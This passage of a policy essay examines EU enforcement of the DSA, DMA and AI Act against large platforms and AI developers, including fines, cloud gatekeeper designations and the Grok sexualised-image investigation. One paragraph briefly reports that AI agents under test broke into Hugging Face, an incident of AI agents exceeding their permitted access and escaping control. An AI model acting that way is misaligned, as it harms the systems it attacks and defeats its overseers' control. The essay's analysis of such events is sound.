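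- Its departments should work more closely with each other and with data protection regulators, perhaps through a joint task force.
- It should hire more enforcement staff before the next EU budget begins in 2028, using levies on the companies, a digital services tax or a share of the fines.
- Civil society groups should have a formal role, and help to replace the American grants they have lost.
- The European Parliament should set up a special committee on technology monopolies, and other governments should press Ireland and Luxembourg to enforce the rules on companies based there.
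- The EU should join forces with countries such as Canada, Brazil, Japan and the UK.

More staff would help almost regardless of what is wrong, and the Commission already charges very large platforms a supervision fee under the DSA. The tax would be riskier because Trump has since threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

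### What the Commission has done since

The Commission has continued to fine large companies since the paper appeared:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Making users pay or accept the combining of their data for advertising |
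| September 2025 | Google | Competition law | €2.95 billion | Favouring its own advertising exchange |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising records and barriers to researchers |
| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million | Failing to deal properly with the risk of illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | Failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |
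| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | Favouring its own services in search and restricting developers on its app store |

The fines are small enough to support the complaint that platforms can treat them as a cost of doing business. The largest DMA fine in the table, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, equals 0.25% of Google's revenue and 0.76% of its profit, according to Trunzik (2026) in *EU-Rekordstrafen*. That is less than three days' profit and a fortieth of the DMA's normal maximum fine.

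A decision also obliges the company to change its conduct. Apple rewrote its App Store terms after its fine, and Meta agreed to offer EU users less personalised advertising from January 2026. Under a plan the Commission accepted in October, Temu must analyse the risks on its marketplace and measure whether its countermeasures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

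None of the DSA fines in the table was for spreading disinformation. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) described the AliExpress penalty, which concerned shopping, as the largest yet under the DSA. The X case was closer to the EPC's subject. As *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains, anyone could buy a checkmark that looked like proof of identity, which made impersonation easier. X's advertising archive was hard to search, and its terms prevented researchers from collecting even public posts. These failings make manipulation harder to detect. The Commission began a separate inquiry into manipulation on X in December 2023, which was still open in January 2026. Its inquiry into election risks on TikTok was also unfinished at the end of 2025.

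On 30 November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Users had sometimes needed up to 20 clicks to report a post. Three days later, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements.

In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a brief for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, Küsters (2026) counted official DMA documents from March 2024 to May 2026 to examine whether American pressure had slowed the Commission down. After Trump's inauguration, the total rose from 3.44 to 4.05 a month, or 18%. Formal enforcement decisions fell from 1.34 to 0.85 a month, or 37%, while press releases increased. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four.

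The 37% difference could be due to chance alone, because Küsters's rates imply only about 14 decisions in each of the two periods he compared, which lasted 10.5 and 16.5 months. The earlier period also includes March 2024, when the rules began to apply and the Commission opened five investigations at once. Küsters acknowledges that the database is selective and that the pattern does not prove political interference.

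Küsters cites a May 2026 article in which von Thun wrote that commissioners had held back an already prepared fine against Google because of American diplomatic pressure. The Commission fined Google €890 million two months later. If von Thun was right, the pressure delayed enforcement but did not stop it.

### Censorship

X could comply with the DSA decision against it without deleting a single post, so the decision is poor evidence for American officials' claim that the EU uses the DSA to censor speech. The US government's own legal arguments are mostly not about censorship either. In September 2026 it asked to support X's and Musk's cases in the EU's General Court, the first challenges to a DSA penalty to reach that court. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Commission had wrongly gone beyond the company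 that runs X to include Musk himself and his unrelated businesses. If the court agrees, the Commission may have to calculate the maximum fine for a privately owned platform from a much smaller turnover. The Commission told reporters that it had plenty of evidence and would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

The best evidence for the American complaint is a letter from August 2024. Just before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to warn Musk about spreading harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter with his colleagues. The letter required nothing, but a regulator with the power to fine a platform had commented on a political interview before it took place. In December 2025 the US imposed visa bans on Breton and four European campaigners against online hate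 and disinformation.

Von Thun and his co-authors reply that removing bots and fake accounts is not censorship, and that the courts can review every Commission decision. This is a good defence of action against fake accounts but a weaker defence of platform bans. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey after a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites in order to block one website. The authors cite the EU's bans on Russian state broadcasters as a precedent, but a government controlled those outlets, whereas a ban on X would also silence its European users.

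### American retaliation

Two days before the Google fine of July 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported calls to investigate the DSA and DMA under Section 301, the US law that allows tariffs in response to trade practices considered unfair. AFP's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) said the fine was likely to raise tensions further.

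The authors think giving in would do more harm. Their view gained some support in August 2025 when, days after the EU and the US had published the terms of their trade deal, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations. But the EU had not given up its digital laws in that deal, so the episode does not show what would have happened if it had.

The paper says little about the damage a fight could do. It notes that the US sold Europe $283 billion of digitally deliverable services in 2021, which gives the EU sales it can threaten to restrict. The figure also shows how much Europeans depend on those services. Küsters points out that German industry relies on American cloud computing as well as American customers, so a ban on cloud providers could hurt the EU before it hurt the US.

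### Whether the law works, and who should enforce it

Others doubt that the DSA reduces harmful content even when the Commission enforces it. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence did so in a study of Polish and Lithuanian accounts, although a sample of accounts cannot show what would have happened without the law. The Commission's own case against Meta is more worrying. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that scam advertisements, some with AI-made impersonations of public figures, had received billions of views in the EU. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, so the company had been reporting on it without doing enough to reduce it. The EPC authors could fairly reply that earlier and tougher enforcement might have prevented this.

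In March 2026, Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, instead proposed an independent EU authority for digital enforcement. Küsters supports such an authority for the DMA, with fixed-term leadership and a protected budget, modelled on the European Central Bank. Commissioners negotiating over tariffs would then no longer decide when to fine companies such as Google.

In their EPC paper, Von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev want more political commitment behind enforcement, and want the Commission to see the companies as political actors. That could make its decisions easier to challenge in court, because EU judges can annul a decision that an institution took mainly for a purpose other than the one the law allows. Küsters cites this rule as a reason not to delay a case to please Washington, but a company could also use it against a fine meant to punish its owner's politics.

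An independent authority would reduce both risks but would be hard to create. It would need new legislation, and EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to an agency. The European Central Bank gets its independence from the EU treaties, which the member states can change only unanimously.

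## From platform power to rules for AI models

In November 2023, fifteen months before their paper on enforcement, Riekeles and von Thun published a commentary for the European Policy Centre that blamed market power for the risks of AI. Two recent events shaped the commentary, *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*. Britain had held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies agreed on voluntary safety testing. Then OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Riekeles and von Thun concluded that nobody should trust such companies to regulate themselves.

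### Why market power would make AI unsafe

They first argue that building a foundation model, which the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model, takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, and that a few technology companies control most of all three. A start-up that lacks them has to accept a one-sided deal with one of these companies or sell itself to one. Their main examples are OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft and Google's purchase of DeepMind.

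The same companies run search engines, browsers and cloud services, and can use them to steer people towards their own AI. More users bring in more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Economists say such a market is prone to "tipping", meaning that once one or two companies get far enough ahead, the rest cannot catch up. The winners could then exploit the businesses and workers who rely on them and decide how the technology develops.

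The safety of these models matters because other companies build products on them. If a model tends to underrate women's CVs, a recruitment tool that uses it may do the same, and so may hundreds of other products. The authors have similar worries about false answers, manipulation and arbitrary decisions.

The step from market power to unsafe AI is the weakest part of the argument. A flaw spreads because many products use the same model, whether or not its developer is a monopolist. More competition would limit the reach of any one flaw, but it could also push developers to release models before testing them properly. The authors concede that even a competitive market would have few developers, because the costs are so high. That is a good reason to regulate the developers whether or not anyone breaks up Google.

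They also complained that the summit had fixated on "far-flung existential risks" and neglected everyday harms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Nobody's survival was at stake, but losing control of AI agents is now a practical problem. It is hard to see how competition policy would have prevented the attack.

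### Who leads in late 2026

The market for AI models has not tipped towards one dominant company. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places, and the lead had changed hands within the previous month. Chinese developers offer models that anyone can download and that are only some months behind the leaders. Google fits the paper's prediction, but Anthropic and OpenAI fit it less well because they began as start-ups and have overtaken Amazon, Apple and Meta.

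But neither could have done so without the large cloud companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of it, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Days later OpenAI agreed to spend another $38 billion with Amazon Web Services. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with chips and data centres, and in November 2025 Anthropic also agreed to spend $30 billion on Azure.

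A developer with three suppliers of computing power can bargain better than a start-up with one. But the same few suppliers get paid whichever developer succeeds, and they own stakes in the successful ones. The paper was therefore more accurate about computing power than about who would make the best models.

### Competition law, audits and new legal duties

The authors want competition authorities to investigate deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups, and to break them up where necessary. EU merger law applies only when one company gains lasting control of another, and in 2024 the Commission decided that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI. A minority stake combined with a long cloud contract can therefore escape merger review.

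Authorities have more power over a company that uses one product to protect another. After Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission opened an antitrust case. In April 2026 it sent Meta new charges as a step towards interim measures that would let the rivals back onto WhatsApp, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA. This is close to what the authors had asked for.

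They thought the AI Act, then under negotiation, would help with audits and disclosure but would not go far enough. The final law covers much of the disclosure they mention, but it does not include a compulsory yearly audit like the DSA's. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly makes up for this. Companies that sign it promise to let outside experts evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the law.

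The most original proposal is to give model developers fiduciary duties. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School has argued that online companies should have such duties towards the people whose data they hold, and so should not use the data against them. Riekeles and von Thun build on his ideas and those of Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago. Under such a duty, a developer that trained its chatbot to steer patients towards an advertiser's drug could be breaking the law even if everything the chatbot said was true.

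It is much less clear whom the developer should be loyal to. When an employer uses a model to sift job applications, the employer and the applicants want different things, and the developer may never have dealt with either. The paper says developers should act "fairly and in the public interest", which is vaguer than loyalty to a client and would be hard for a court to apply. In 2019 the American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another problem with Balkin's idea. Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. Khan and Pozen also feared that Balkin's idea would distract from breaking up dominant companies, which Riekeles and von Thun also want to do.

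Alternatively or additionally, the authors would treat the largest companies as public utilities, or "common carriers" in American terms. A railway with this status cannot turn away one shipper's goods as a favour to another. Similarly, Amazon could not penalise an AI developer for competing with its own AI by charging it more for computing power. The idea works less well for the models themselves, because a developer sometimes has a good reason to refuse a customer, such as one who keeps asking for help with cyberattacks. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration*, a later brief that von Thun wrote with two colleagues, recommends utility regulation for cloud computing specifically.

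### Folkman and the burden on European companies

Folkman (2024) was just as worried about monopoly but explained Europe's weakness differently. *Europe's AI sector needs both more and less regulation* began with Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which removed a potential competitor. He thought competition in AI could weaken too, because users' data improves the models and newcomers cannot easily afford to run them. He therefore wanted firm competition enforcement, as Riekeles and von Thun did.

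But he denied that lax enforcement was the reason Europe had produced no technology giants. He blamed a shortage of venture capital, a fragmented single market and regulation, including the AI Act, which he said placed "large administrative burdens" on companies with few resources. The only European challenger he named was the French start-up Mistral, which had recently entered a partnership with Microsoft.

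The November 2023 commentary treated the draft AI Act as too weak, while Folkman's op-ed eleven months later treated the finished law as too heavy. Both objections could be met if the strictest duties applied only to dominant companies, but the Act's strictest rules for models depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, not on market share. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral crossed the computing threshold in 2024 with Mistral Large 2, although the company was far from dominant.

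Folkman gives no figures for the burden, so his op-ed cannot show whether the AI Act holds start-ups back more than lack of capital does. His emphasis had changed three months later, when he and von Thun argued that European start-ups needed tough rules to make room for them. The EU has since moved some way towards his earlier position by postponing most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it has kept model developers' duties.

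### The DMA, cloud computing and AI

Riekeles and von Thun suggested the DMA as one way to create utility-like duties, and the Commission is now trying to apply it to cloud computing. In November 2025 it began investigating whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds.

In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both qualify. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and AI as reasons. In the Commission's view, AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud provider, and AWS and Azure seemed to be keeping much of the extra demand from AI. This is the best official support for the authors' theory that companies can extend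 an old dominance into AI.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to make the designations that month. The Commission had still not done so on 6 December, when *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that it would. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

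The DMA's duties, many of which concern app stores, search and marketplaces, may not have much effect on the cloud market. The Commission is investigating this separately. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission has signalled that it may make "targeted changes", possibly through a delegated act, which would let it update the duties without a new law.

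In its April review, the European Commission decided to rely on the existing DMA for AI. The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants, and the Commission will examine whether some AI services belong in that category. The category might cover a popular chatbot, but probably not the underlying model that other businesses pay to use. The Commission has also started proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data. The Open Markets Institute, where von Thun works, urged the Commission to reconsider the review's conclusions.

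Even a broader DMA would leave out much of what the 2023 commentary was about. It can make a cloud provider treat customers more fairly, but it does not require anyone to test a model for bias or dangerous abilities, which remains a matter for the AI Act.

### Grok on X

In early 2024, von Thun pointed out in *EU does not need to wait for the AI Act to act* that most of the AI Act would apply only from mid-2026, and urged the EU to use its existing powers in the meantime. Grok, xAI's chatbot, became the test of those powers, though under the DSA rather than the competition rules he had in mind.

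In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. It produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates reported in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. Courts might not class all of them as abuse material, but the scale is alarming even if the estimate is far off.

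The Commission had sent X questions about Grok the previous September, including some about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written, according to IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. By then X had already restricted the editing of photographs of real people after an international outcry.

The DSA applies because X is a very large online platform and Grok is built into it. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching features that would greatly change those risks. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports had not assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either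 part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out of the reports. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to omit their chatbots from theirs.

The Commission also extended its older inquiry into X's recommender system to cover the company's planned switch to one based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. This may matter more for elections than the image scandal. If a language model chooses which political posts people see, X has to assess and reduce the risks, just as it would with an older algorithm.

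The AI Act applies to xAI as the developer of the model, but it offered little help in January 2026. The Commission could not yet fine model developers, and the duty to label deepfakes had not yet taken effect. A label would not have helped much anyway, since a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake. The code of practice that xAI partly signed requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Sexualised images are not among them, though a company could identify them as a risk to fundamental rights.

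The two laws leave some gaps. If someone makes an image in Grok's separate app and sends it privately, X's duties may not apply, unless the Commission treats the app as part of X or a related system. Victims then depend mainly on national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, should narrow this gap.

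Missing rules were only part of the problem. Writing in January, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2026) observed in *X’s Grok case exposes EU digital enforcement pitfalls* that the AI Act, the DSA and national laws all applied in theory. Critics still found the EU too slow. The Commission could have sought interim measures under the DSA while Grok was still producing the images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs the new ban or should first enforce the laws it has.

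Grok also complicates the theory that unsafe AI comes from dominant AI companies. xAI was a challenger, and its safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. xAI seems to have relaxed its limits partly to stand out from competitors. Market power still mattered, because X gave the images an immediate public audience. The case strongly supports Riekeles and von Thun's criticism of voluntary safeguards, which xAI was free to neglect.

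The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the European Commission can impose measures on X or accept commitments from it. A decision may take a long time. The Commission opened its case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and needed more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings.

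The AI Act may be no quicker to enforce than the DMA and no better protected from politics. The AI Office, which supervises model developers, is part of the Commission, so Küsters expects American pressure to affect it as it does the DMA's enforcers. His proposed independent authority would take over DMA cases but leave the AI Office in the Commission.
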